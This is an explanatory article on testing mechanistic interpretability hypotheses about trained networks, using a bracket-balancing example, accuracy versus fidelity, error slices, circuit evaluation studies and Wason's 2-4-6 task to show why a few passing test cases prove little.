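# Testing a mechanistic hypothesis about a trained network with targeted inputs

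## What a mechanistic hypothesis claims

A mechanistic hypothesis is a claim about the procedure a trained neural network carries out internally, precise enough that someone could write the procedure as a program. Such claims are the main product of mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The easiest way to test a hypothesis like this is to choose some inputs, work out what the claimed procedure would return for each, and compare that with what the network returns. This test is also easy to do badly. A false hypothesis can pass if the researcher picks inputs on which almost any procedure would give the same answer, or compares the wrong two things.

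### Networks and where their procedures come from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns an input into a list of numbers and passes them through several layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives using its weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function. The result is an output such as "yes" or "no". A training program sets the weights by running the network on training examples, which are inputs paired with correct answers, and shifting each weight slightly to bring the outputs closer to those answers. Developers then score the trained network on held-out test examples, which were not used in training, because a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

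Training does not specify which procedure a network should use, since any setting of the weights that yields the right answers is acceptable. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka repeat a common comparison with a compiled computer program. The weights are like machine code, which runs well but which hardly anyone can read, and the researcher is trying to recover something like the source code.

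A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. At step k it computes a new state from the old state and the new symbol, s(k) = g(s(k−1), x(k)), using the same weights at every step. It derives its answer from the last state, so any information it uses from the start of a long sequence has to stay in the hidden state until the end. Researchers were studying hidden states long before the term "mechanistic interpretability" was in use. According to Barez and colleagues, Jeffrey Elman traced how the hidden state changed over the course of a sentence in 1991, and in the mid-2010s others found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and brackets.

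A transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, processes all the positions of a sequence in parallel and passes information between them through attention heads. For each position, a head computes a set of positive weights, summing to one, over the positions in the sequence. It uses these weights to average the information at those positions, then adds a transformed version of the average to what the network already holds at the position being updated. Other parts of each layer transform each position separately.

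### The bracket task and a shallow rule

In the example used from here on, a network must decide whether a string of opening and closing brackets is balanced, meaning that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket later. The standard method is to keep a running depth that starts at zero, goes up by one for each `(`, and goes down by one for each `)`. The string is balanced if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero.

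A shallower rule returns "yes" when the string has equal numbers of each bracket, starts with `(` and ends with `)`. Otherwise it returns "no".

| String | Correct answer | Shallow rule | Reason for the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | two of each, correct start and end |
| `(()` | no | no | two opening brackets, one closing |
| `)(` | no | no | starts with `)` |

Anyone who saw only these three rows could reasonably call the rule correct, and it is right on every string of up to five symbols. The shortest string it gets wrong is `())(()`, where the third symbol is a closing bracket with no partner.

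The shallow rule is a realistic candidate because a transformer could carry out most of it with very little computation. An attention head could give every position the same weight, 1/n for a string of n symbols, and read +1 from each `(` and −1 from each `)`. Its output would be the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, divided by n, which is zero exactly when the counts are equal. Checking the first and last symbols takes little more computation. Tracking the running depth also requires the order of the symbols. A recurrent network might do that by storing the depth as one number in its hidden state and using another as a flag that switches on if the depth ever drops below zero. Training could plausibly produce either mechanism, and the table above doesn't show which one a particular network has, because it compares a rule with the correct answers and includes no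 network's outputs.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Three functions of an input x are in play. Write t(x) for the correct answer to the task, f(x) for the output the network actually gives, and h(x) for the output the hypothesis predicts that the network will give. Two measures compare them:

accuracy = the probability that f(x) = t(x), for x drawn from D

fidelity = the probability that h(x) = f(x), for x drawn from D

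Here D is the input distribution, which determines how often each kind of input appears in testing. Neither figure means much without a stated D. A network that follows the shallow rule is 100 percent accurate if D contains only strings of up to five symbols, and less accurate if D includes longer ones.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) start a formal definition from the same comparison. They treat an interpretation as a program in a human-readable language and require, at minimum, that its outputs equal the network's with high probability over a stated distribution. They consider agreement on every input much too strong a requirement in practice. They also note that the test inputs need no labels. Because the definition of fidelity does not include the correct answer t, a researcher can measure fidelity on inputs for which nobody knows t.

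Suppose a network uses the shallow rule, and two researchers disagree about whether it uses that rule or tracks depth. On `())(()`, the correct answer is "no", but the network outputs "yes". The depth hypothesis predicts "no", and the shallow-rule hypothesis predicts "yes". If the researchers check these predictions against the correct answer instead of the network's output, they will reject the true hypothesis and keep the false one.

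It is easy to check a hypothesis against the correct answers by mistake, instead of against the network's outputs, partly because the terms are similar. *Fidelity* is a kind of accuracy, measured against the network's outputs. *ERIC* (2020), a paper on extracting rules from convolutional networks, defines it as "the accuracy of the approximation with respect to the outputs of the original model". Checking against the correct answers is also convenient, since a test set usually includes them. And when a network is right nearly all the time, checking against t can seem the same as checking against f, because the two functions differ only on the inputs where the network errs.

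Task accuracy only loosely constrains fidelity, the share of inputs on which the hypothesised program and the network give the same answer. Suppose the task has yes-or-no answers and both are right on 90 percent of inputs. Fidelity is 100 percent if they err on exactly the same inputs, 80 percent if they never err on the same one, and somewhere in between if their errors partly overlap.

A baseline for fidelity is the emptiest hypothesis, "the network gives the correct answer". For this hypothesis, h and t are the same function, so its fidelity equals the network's accuracy. If a network is 97 percent accurate, a hypothesis with 97 percent fidelity predicts its outputs no better than a restatement of the task does. To predict them better, the hypothesis must correctly predict some of the network's mistakes.

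In work on extracting readable rules from networks, Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called this problem the fidelity-accuracy dilemma, because a rule cannot match both the network and the truth where the network is wrong. He resolved it by separating two goals. Someone who extracts rules *using* a network wants good rules for the task and should care about accuracy, while someone who extracts rules *for* a network wants to know what the network does and should care about fidelity. A mechanistic hypothesis serves the second goal. The method in *NN2Rules* (2022) decomposes a network completely into a list of rules that always agrees with it, so the list reproduces every error and has the same accuracy on test data as the network.

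An explanation with high but imperfect fidelity can miss important parts of a network's behaviour. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple stand-in models to networks that predict numerical quantities. Some stand-ins followed the network's outputs closely but lost the improvement in prediction that had made the network better than a simple model. In several cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. These were regression tasks, where fidelity measures how close the outputs are rather than whether they are equal, so the numbers do not carry over to brackets. The pattern plausibly does, and the small part of the network's behaviour that an explanation misses may be the interesting part.

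### Why researchers form such claims, and why the claims need testing

A mechanistic hypothesis is useful because it can predict what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals.

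We can't reliably infer a network's procedure from its task. For example, a small transformer learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

According to Sharkey and colleagues, researchers usually reach a hypothesis in three steps. They break the network into parts, describe what each part seems to do, and then validate the descriptions. In the bracket case, someone might notice an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the string, suspect that it compares the counts, and write down the shallow rule. That completes the second step, but the rule is still a guess because it hasn't been validated.

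Sharkey and colleagues write that treating hypotheses as conclusions has been regrettably common in the field. They support this with examples but don't estimate how often it happens. In one example, human annotators assigned very different meanings to the same internal direction of BERT, a language model, depending on which data set their example sentences came from. Each interpretation looked convincing on its own examples. The following year, Barez and colleagues found that researchers still often validated their methods by intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing.

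Sharkey and colleagues propose testing a hypothesis by whether it makes good predictions about the network's behaviour. One of the several forms of validation they list is that a good explanation should help to identify and explain cases where a network does not do what people expect. For example, one group of researchers used their account of a game-playing agent to explain why it sometimes missed the maximum reward. This fits the arithmetic above, because failures are the cases where a real hypothesis can predict better than the empty one.

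The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that claims about a network's insides should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It rates four common families of methods and finds that none currently meets all three standards. In a test with chosen inputs, a hypothesis is falsifiable if, for some input, it predicts an output that the network might not give. The shallow rule easily meets this condition, but "the network looks at the overall structure of the string" does not, because it fits any answer to any string.

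An explanation should also stay useful beyond the few examples on which someone discovered it, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. The text cautions that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter on rare inputs. A researcher who found the shallow rule by studying strings of four symbols has good reason to believe it, but has never seen the kind of string on which the rule's limits matter.

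### What an input test cannot see

An input test reveals only a network's outputs, so it can't distinguish between two procedures that give the same output on every possible input. In the bracket task, for example, one program could track the running depth, while another could repeatedly delete an adjacent pair `()` until no pairs remain, then return "yes" if the string is empty. Both programs always give the same answer, but they compute it differently. A network that answers every string correctly might be using either procedure, or a different one.

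Palumbo and colleagues studied a small transformer trained to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables can be true. They concluded that its early layers parse the formula into clauses and its later layers try out assignments of true and false to the variables. The network's yes-or-no answers can't support the claim that it tries out assignments, because any correct method gives the same answers. Palumbo and colleagues therefore require each step of the proposed program to match the corresponding stage of the network, in addition to matching its outputs. Testing this requires access to the network's internal values, and often an intervention, in which the researcher changes one of those values during a run to see what depends on it.

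The same gap appears in other kinds of model. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement of outputs external fidelity and notes that it does not guarantee a faithful account of how the original model decides. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined open language models as stand-ins for closed ones and found that agreement in predictions did not imply agreement in attributions, that is, in which parts of the input drove the output.

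More often the rival procedures do give different outputs on some inputs, but the available data don't include any of those inputs. Lee and colleagues construct an example from machine translation into Spanish, where the word for "the" has a gender. In their toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that produces the masculine *el* might be responding to "doctor" or to "male", and no sentence in the data can show which, though a sentence about a male nurse could. For a network that seems to judge brackets correctly, `())(()` is a similar test. The running depth gives "no" and the shallow rule gives "yes", so the network's output can match only one of them.

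## What an overall accuracy figure hides

Strings like `())(()` are a small share of random bracket strings. Because accuracy is an average over the input distribution, a network can get every one of these strings wrong and still have high accuracy.

A slice is a subset of inputs defined by a shared property, such as "starts with a closing bracket". If a set of slices covers every input and no two slices overlap, then

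accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

where wᵢ is the probability that an input drawn from D falls in slice i, and aᵢ is the network's accuracy within that slice. The weights depend only on how often each kind of input turns up in D. A slice that matters a great deal to the researcher gets a tiny weight if it is rare.

The formula also implies that if the overall error rate is e, the error rate within a slice of weight w is at most e/w. For a network that is 97 percent accurate, a slice containing half of all inputs has an error rate of at most 6 percent, and a slice containing a tenth of them has at most 30 percent. The network can fail on every input in a slice with a weight of 3 percent or less. The same overall figure can come from scattered mistakes or from a systematic error, meaning failure on all or most of a slice that someone could describe in advance.

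### The shallow bracket rule at length 40

Take strings of 40 brackets, each bracket chosen by a fair coin flip. There are 2^40 of them, about 1.1 trillion. The shallow rule returns "yes" when the string starts with `(`, ends with `)` and has 20 of each bracket. With the two ends fixed, the 38 positions in between must hold 19 of each bracket, which can happen in C(38,19) = 35,345,263,800 ways. The number of balanced strings is the 20th Catalan number, C(40,20)/21 = 6,564,120,420. Every balanced string meets the rule's three conditions, so the rule errs exactly on the strings that meet them without being balanced:

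(C(38,19) − Catalan(20)) / 2^40 = 28,781,143,380 / 2^40 ≈ 2.6 percent

A network that followed the rule would therefore be 97.4 percent accurate. Split into slices, the same figure looks like this:

| Slice | Share of strings | Rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks at least one of the three conditions | 96.8% | 100% |
| Balanced | 0.6% | 100% |
| Meets all three conditions, but the depth falls below zero | 2.6% | 0% |

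Almost all of the score comes from the top row, where most strings are easy to classify. In 87.5 percent of random strings the two counts differ, so the string can't be balanced whatever the order of its brackets. In another 9.3 percent the counts are equal but the first or last bracket is wrong. The answer depends on the order of the brackets in between only in the bottom two rows, and there the rule always returns "yes". Only about 19 percent of the strings labeled balanced by the rule are actually balanced.

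A program that always returns "no" does better still. It is 99.4 percent accurate, because it is wrong only on the balanced strings.

A common fix is to average the accuracy on balanced strings with the accuracy on unbalanced strings, so that each class counts equally. The constant "no" then drops to 50 percent, but the shallow rule still scores 98.7 percent because the strings it gets wrong are a small part of the unbalanced class. The same rule would score 50 percent if D instead contained equal numbers of balanced strings and strings from the bottom row.

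### Fidelity on the network's errors

The same dilution affects fidelity. Divide the inputs into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong:

fidelity = accuracy × (fidelity on correct answers) + (1 − accuracy) × (fidelity on errors)

The empty hypothesis, "the network does the task", matches the network's output on every input the network gets right and on none that it gets wrong, so the hypothesis's fidelity equals the network's accuracy.

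Suppose a network does follow the shallow rule, and several people propose hypotheses about it. On random strings of length 40 they would score as follows:

| Hypothesis about the network | Overall fidelity | On its correct answers | On its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task by tracking depth | 97.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Always returns "no" | 96.8% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Returns "yes" when the counts are equal | 90.7% | 90.4% | 100% |
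| Always returns "yes" | 3.2% | 0.6% | 100% |
| Follows the shallow rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The depth-tracking hypothesis scores almost seven points higher in overall fidelity than the count-comparison hypothesis, even though the network mostly compares counts and doesn't track depth at all. The count hypothesis leaves out the network's check on the first and last symbols, so it mispredicts the network's output on 9.3 percent of random strings. The depth hypothesis gets the whole procedure wrong but mispredicts the output on only 2.6 percent.

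Fidelity on errors is more informative because the empty hypothesis scores zero on it. But it is not enough by itself, because the useless hypothesis in the fourth row, "always returns yes", also predicts every error. So the two columns on the right have to be read together.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, made this measurement on published circuits, which are small subsets of a language model's components that are supposed to account for its behaviour on one task. To test a circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with uninformative values, such as averages over other inputs, and check whether the model still behaves the same way. In the main task, each prompt mentions two names and then repeats one, and the correct continuation is the other name. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, gave the wrong name the higher probability on 884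 of 100,000 such prompts, an accuracy of 99.1 percent.

With averages as the replacement values, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3 to 99.5 percent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 percent of its errors. The best-known circuit, a set of 26 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand, reproduced 15.2 percent of the errors, yet it scored 0.956 on the usual scale, where 1 means that the circuit preserves the model's average preference for the right name. Weighting its two agreement rates by how often the model is right and wrong gives an overall fidelity of about 98.8 percent, slightly below the 99.1 percent for the hypothesis "the model does the task". This comparison doesn't refute the circuit, which is also a claim about which components matter, but the agreement rate by itself isn't evidence for it either.

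Zhang and colleagues have fairly good evidence that the missing errors are not just random noise and that a compact account can capture many of them. They searched for pieces to put back into the hand-built circuit, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, and added 63. On 26,000 fresh prompts with 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34 to 98.93 percent. Random additions with matching structure reproduced at most 41.3 percent of the errors.

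In some of the newly reproduced errors, the object in the sentence was affecting which name the model picked. Zhang and colleagues changed the object to "snack" in an altered prompt, then fed the information about the object from that prompt to the added heads. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. A researcher whose account of the task mentioned only names would have had no reason to try this.

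Their work also shows that fidelity on errors can be high for a bad reason, as with "always returns yes". In one of their follow-ups, shifting the outputs towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors as a more elaborate repair that used replacement values taken from error prompts. A fair comparison holds agreement on correct answers fixed. When that agreement was matched to the 63-piece extension's, the shift reproduced 20.4 percent of errors, while the extension reproduced 75.1 percent.

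Agreement on errors can also be low simply because networks tend to err where two answers are nearly tied, and a slightly imperfect copy may choose the other answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors only with correct answers that were equally close to a tie, several of the gaps between agreement on errors and agreement on correct answers shrank on multiple-choice science questions. In one setting, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0 to 46.7 percent, below the 54.9 percent for errors. The gap remained in the name task.

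The measure also requires enough errors to count. Zhang and colleagues dropped two tasks on which the models made only seven and five errors in the public test data, and the measure is undefined for a network that makes no errors. They call the measure a necessary but not sufficient test, which seems right, since two different procedures can make the same mistakes.

Choosing between circuits by their average scores can also lead to the wrong choice. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size, made by controlled edits to reference circuits so that a better candidate is always available. On two tasks, with the rest of the network set to zero, there were pairs in which the circuit with the better average score did about 25 percentage points worse than the other on held-out behaviour.

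### Casper's transformer challenge

A small puzzle from 2023 shows that errors can be hard to explain even when the agreement rate is high. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two networks that Stephen Casper trained on secret labelling rules and then offered to other researchers to explain. He wanted test cases that those researchers hadn't picked for convenience.

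The second network was a one-layer transformer. Its input was a pair of whole numbers x and y, each from 0 to 112, and its output was a label, 0 or 1. The secret rule computed a score:

1. Start at zero. Add 3 if x² < 200√y, and subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
2. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the score.
3. If x + y < 133 and the score is now below −3, add 5.5.
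4. The label is 0 if the final score is negative, and 1 otherwise.

The labels can be drawn as a grid with one row for each x. The remainder in step 2 depends only on x and produces irregular horizontal bars. The conditions in step 1 produce two curved boundaries, and the condition in step 3 produces a straight one.

Casper trained the network on half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs and reported an accuracy of 97.27 percent on the other half. Accuracy over all pairs is 98.6 percent, which leaves about 180 errors. These errors cluster near the curved boundaries, while the network reproduces the horizontal bars well.

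Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both puzzles. They first froze the transformer's attention at its average values, which left 92.9 percent of its answers unchanged. In the frozen network, the internal state that determines the label is a sum of one contribution from x and one from y. The label depends almost entirely on two directions in that state, which the solvers called filters. For each filter, the network stores a number for every possible x and every possible y. A filter passes if the numbers for the given x and y add up to more than a threshold, and the network returns 1 when both filters pass.

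This program needs just four lists of stored numbers and contains no squares or square roots. The solvers concluded that the network had largely memorised the shapes in the picture, in compressed form. They argued that nobody could read the secret rule off the weights because the network had never learned it.

The two-filter program matched the frozen network on 97.9 percent of pairs, but the full network on only 91.5 percent. A version that read the filter values from the full network's internal state reached 97.4 percent. The empty hypothesis, "the network gives the correct label", scores 98.6 percent, so the mechanistic account has lower overall fidelity than a restatement of the task. This comparison is a little unfair to the solvers, who also had evidence from interventions inside the network, and whose account explains how the network gets its answers. But something other than the agreement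 rate has to show the account's value, and the 180 errors are an obvious place to look.

Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". He had asked for the labelling program and got a good argument that it couldn't be recovered. He thought the network was filling in labels from nearby points instead of running a coherent algorithm, and he took this as a counterexample to the hope that trained networks contain neat, discoverable programs. He also objected that the solution didn't explain why the errors lay along the curves. This second objection seems more useful, because an account of what a network does should include where it goes wrong.

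Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, proposed that the network stores, for each row, the value of y at which the label changes, and compares the actual y with that cutoff. In row 40, for example, the label is 0 for y up to 64 and 1 from 65 on, so the cutoff is 64.5. The network can look up a whole row's pattern from x, which would explain why it gets the horizontal bars right. But along a curve the cutoff shifts from row to row, and the comparison needs an accurate value of y. If the network represents y imprecisely, it will make mistakes right next to the cutoffs and almost nowhere else.

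To test this, Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it worked this way. It reproduced all 12,769 labels, but only after he added a step that his hypothesis had not included. When he added random noise to its representation of y, errors appeared near the boundaries. Many looked like the trained network's errors, but one region did not match, and he called the comparison unscientific. He became slightly less confident in his hypothesis after another experiment, in which a simple linear readout of the internal state predicted 85.2 percent of the trained network's outputs but only 75.5 percent of the hand-built network's. The second figure rose to 84.0 percent after he changed how the hand-built network combined x and y.

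Later measurements on the trained network fit the idea of an imprecise y. A linear readout recovers x from the internal state every time, but y only 78 percent of the time. The network also makes more errors as rows become more complex, with none in rows of a single label, some in rows where the label changes once, and more in rows where it changes twice. These groups are proper slices because they can be defined before running the network.

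These results don't settle which account is right. Four neurons, deliberately chosen from the network's 1,024, reproduce 98.7 percent of its answers, but the empty hypothesis reproduces 98.6 percent, so the figure is only weak support for an account built on those neurons. A direct comparison would count, pair by pair, how many of the roughly 180 errors each account predicts.

### Five exceptions in an otherwise uniform network

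Alejandro Acelas built a more extreme case, also as a challenge for other researchers. His transformer reads 12 number tokens and returns six of them. On more than 99.999 percent of possible inputs, it copies every other position. He also trained it to make five exceptions, each for about 10,000 sequences that share a pattern. For example, it might copy the first three and last three positions instead when every token is a multiple of 3. If just one token breaks the pattern, the network copies every other position as usual.

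If D gives every input the same probability, the hypothesis that the network copies every other position has a fidelity above 99.999 percent, but it is wrong about all five exceptions. Acelas asked participants not to run more than about a thousand inputs per batch, and a random batch of that size would almost certainly contain none of them.

Measuring fidelity on errors doesn't help here, because the exceptions aren't errors. Acelas trained the network to behave that way, and its accuracy on each of the five patterns is above 98 percent. A researcher needs to measure fidelity on each slice, which requires knowing or guessing the slices. Acelas chose patterns that a transformer could easily recognise and that people would struggle to spot from examples, so his network shows that such exceptions are possible but not how often ordinary training produces them.

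### Finding failing slices automatically

In the bracket example, the failing slice was easy to name because the rule was known. Usually, a researcher has a set of errors but doesn't know what they have in common. Slice-discovery methods are designed to find this. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the target as a subset whose average loss exceeds the overall average by at least a chosen threshold and which is coherent enough for a person to interpret. Without the coherence requirement, the set of all errors would qualify, even though it wouldn't show what they share. The search needs data held out from training, since a deep network often fits its training examples almost perfectly.

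Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, work with image classifiers that first predict concepts people can name, such as "medium size", and then compute the label from those concepts. Their method collects the classifier's errors, finds the concepts whose values most affect the output, and groups errors that share a pattern of concept mistakes. They tested it on four data sets with known failing slices, such as water birds photographed on land. They took the ten images that each method ranked as most typical of a slice and counted how many belonged to it. CB-SLICE scored between 78 and 100 percent, depending on the data set and how the classifier was trained. On the same classifiers, Domino, an established method, scored between 41 and 86 percent, and plain clustering never scored above 21 percent.

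The method also found a failure that nobody had planted. In a task where the network adds two handwritten digits, it misread certain 3s on the right as 2s and returned 5 where the sum was 6. This finding is close to what a mechanistic hypothesis should provide, since it specifies both the inputs that fail and the wrong answer they get. However, someone must label the concepts in advance, and the method can't identify the concept behind a failure if it is missing from the list.

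Human judgement can stand in for some of that labelling. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to recognise members of a slice and let it choose which examples to show a person next. Using online comments from a toxicity data set, they found that a few hundred labels were enough for slices with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians. Other slices, such as comments that readers had marked "sad", showed little improvement with fewer than 1,000 labels. On a slice called "disagree", their best detector reached 85.8 percent accuracy using 250 of 12,504 available labels. That figure is also an overall accuracy, and a detector that always answered "not a member" would match it if 14.2 percent of the comments belonged to the slice.

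Other methods generate new inputs instead of sorting old ones. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write questions with checkable answers for another. It alternates between trying new topics and making small changes to questions the target has already failed, then groups the failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older open model from Meta, it found 19 groups of failures, compared with 4 from existing benchmarks. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 11, compared with 2. Across five target models, however, between 32 and 51 percent of the failures didn't fit into any group. The target models got between 31 and 90 percent of the generated questions wrong, but these rates don't estimate their ordinary error rates, because the method searches for questions they will fail.

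With many models to compare, the groups can be formed without describing the inputs. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 2,664 test tasks by which of 18 language models passed and failed them. A sample of 50 tasks chosen using these groups gave a Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.81, compared with 0.34 for a random selection. The pattern of which tasks fail together apparently contains information that an average loses. It doesn't explain why they fail together, so a person still has to look at a group and guess the shared property.

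For testing a mechanistic hypothesis, these methods are most useful for suggesting slices. A search through thousands of possible groupings will find some with high failure rates by chance. To check whether a suggested slice is real, the researcher should write down the property that defines it, draw fresh inputs with that property, and measure the failure rate on those.

### When overall accuracy is the right measure

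Overall accuracy is the right figure when only the number of mistakes matters. For that figure to be useful, the test inputs must be drawn in the same way as the inputs the network will receive in use, and all errors must matter about equally. If someone had to sort a trillion random strings of length 40 and paid one cent for each mistake, the shallow rule would be 97.4 percent accurate, and the program that always returns "no" would be the better choice. This may seem absurd because hardly anyone who wants a bracket checker is in that position, and most care much more about strings that look balanced.

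Overall accuracy is also useful for comparing two versions of a network on the same test set or following progress during training. It can rule out large failures. If a network is 99.99 percent accurate, its error rate can't be above 1 percent on any slice that contains at least a hundredth of the inputs.

Overall fidelity is similarly useful to someone who plans to replace a network with a simpler program on the same kind of inputs, because it shows how often the two will differ. But the truth of a claim about the network's procedure doesn't depend on how often each input occurs in D. A network may fail to keep track of whether the depth has fallen below zero even if random strings rarely reveal the failure.

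## Why a few passing cases prove little

Suppose a researcher believes that a network tracks the running depth of a bracket string. They try five strings, and the network's output matches the prediction every time. The strength of this evidence depends on what other procedures would have returned on the same strings.

### Odds against a rival

Bayes' rule, written in terms of odds, makes this exact:

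posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | hypothesis) / P(result | rival)

A rival is another procedure that fits everything observed so far but differs from the hypothesis on some input. Prior odds of 2 mean that, before the test, the researcher considered the hypothesis twice as probable as the rival. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under the hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival.

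A researcher starts with even odds between depth tracking and the shallow rule. The two procedures agree on `(())`, so if the network returns "yes", the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. They also agree on all 62 strings of one to five symbols. The researcher could run every one of them, find a match every time, and have no more reason than before to prefer depth tracking. The matches would count only against cruder rivals, such as "always returns no", which fails on `()`.

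On `())(()`, only depth tracking predicts "no". Suppose the researcher assumes that a network departs from its usual procedure on 1 percent of inputs. The probability of "no" is then 0.99 under depth tracking and 0.01 under the shallow rule, so an output of "no" raises the odds in favor of depth tracking from even to 99 to 1.

Random strings are a mixture of these two cases. At length 40, a random string separates the two procedures with probability 2.6 percent, which is the shallow rule's error rate. Someone who knows only that 20 random strings all matched, and ignores slips, should multiply the odds in favour of depth tracking by about 1.7. Someone who also looks at the strings can be more precise, because the multiplier is 1 if none of the 20 separates the procedures and very large if even one does. Both procedures are short programs, so it takes very little compute to run the shallow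 rule on every test string and see which strings separate them.

### Refutation and its assumptions

The philosopher Karl Popper made the asymmetry between refutation and confirmation central to his account of science. A general law covers more cases than anyone can check, so agreeing cases never prove it, but one disagreeing case shows that it is false. The psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) write in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that a single conclusive failure can counter a lifetime of successes, though they admit that this puts the point "somewhat simplistically".

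Stated as a law, a mechanistic hypothesis is that the program and the network agree on every input. Many researchers make a weaker claim, for example that the two agree on 99 percent of inputs drawn from D. One counterexample doesn't refute that claim, so the researcher has to estimate a failure rate. They should also state before testing what failure rate would make them reject the hypothesis. Otherwise they can dismiss any failure as part of the remaining 1 percent.

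A well-known objection to Popper, usually credited to the physicist Pierre Duhem, is that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about how the test works. If a network returns "yes" on `())(()`, the result refutes depth tracking only if the network received that string and the researcher derived the prediction correctly and read the output correctly. A language model may read two adjacent brackets as one symbol. A program that pads short strings to a fixed length may add a filler symbol that the network rarely saw in training. Either could make a network that normally tracks depth fail the test.

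The objection is fairly strong against claims about a network's parts. Sharkey and colleagues note that when a test invalidates such a claim, researchers must improve either their description of the parts or the way they divided the network into parts. The failed test doesn't show which of the two needs improving.

A counterexample is still strong evidence even if the set-up might be faulty. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of a fault, and a faulty set-up gives either answer equally often. An output of "yes" on `())(()` then has a probability of 1 percent under depth tracking and 99 percent under the shallow rule, so it divides the odds of depth tracking against the shallow rule by 99. Easy strings help check the set-up. Both hypotheses predict "yes" on `()`, so an output of "no" would reveal that someone had swapped the "yes" and "no" labels.

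### Wason's number task

Peter Wason designed an experiment in which people could easily collect passing cases that didn't show their guess was right. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule relating three numbers. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down their own triples, with a reason for each, and Wason told them after each one whether it fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

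Only six students gave the correct rule at their first announcement. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos, and one never announced any rule. A typical student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four fit, and she announced that each number was two more than the one before. But any triple that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so the correct rule predicted the same four answers, and the likelihood ratio was 1 each time.

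The students whose first rule was right wrote an average of 8 triples before announcing it, compared with 3.7 for those whose first rule was wrong. Wason also compared each student's triples with the reasons the student had given. For every triple compatible with those reasons, the successful students wrote an average of 1.79 incompatible ones, while the unsuccessful students wrote 0.24. Of the 22 students who announced a wrong rule, 15 hadn't written any incompatible triples.

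A "no" from the experimenter was not enough to eliminate a wrong rule. The triple 6, 4, 2 doesn't fit the correct rule, but it doesn't fit "goes up in twos" either. To eliminate that rule, a student needed a triple such as 2, 6, 10, which fits the correct rule but doesn't go up in twos.

The experiment was small, and Wason suggested that some students may have expected a familiar kind of number puzzle with only one possible answer. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule at their next attempt. Hearing once that they were wrong was apparently enough to make these ten look for alternatives.

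### When testing expected positives works

Klayman and Ha argued that testing cases one expects to fit a hypothesis, which they called a positive test strategy, is often sensible, depending on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. They disagreed with the common conclusion from Wason's task that people should stop testing such cases.

In the bracket task, a positive test uses a string on which the hypothesis predicts "yes", and a negative test uses one on which it predicts "no". For strings of length 40, drawn at random from each group, the chance that one test finds a counterexample is:

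| Researcher's hypothesis | What the network does | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks depth | Follows the shallow rule | 0% | 2.6% |
| Follows the shallow rule | Tracks depth | 81% | 0% |

A researcher who wrongly believes that the network tracks depth is in the same position as Wason's students. The network returns "yes" on every balanced string and on many others, so no balanced string can reveal the mistake. If the researcher instead wrongly believes that the network uses the shallow rule, positive tests are very effective, because most strings that meet the rule's conditions are unbalanced. The common advice to test cases that don't fit the hypothesis would then be useless.

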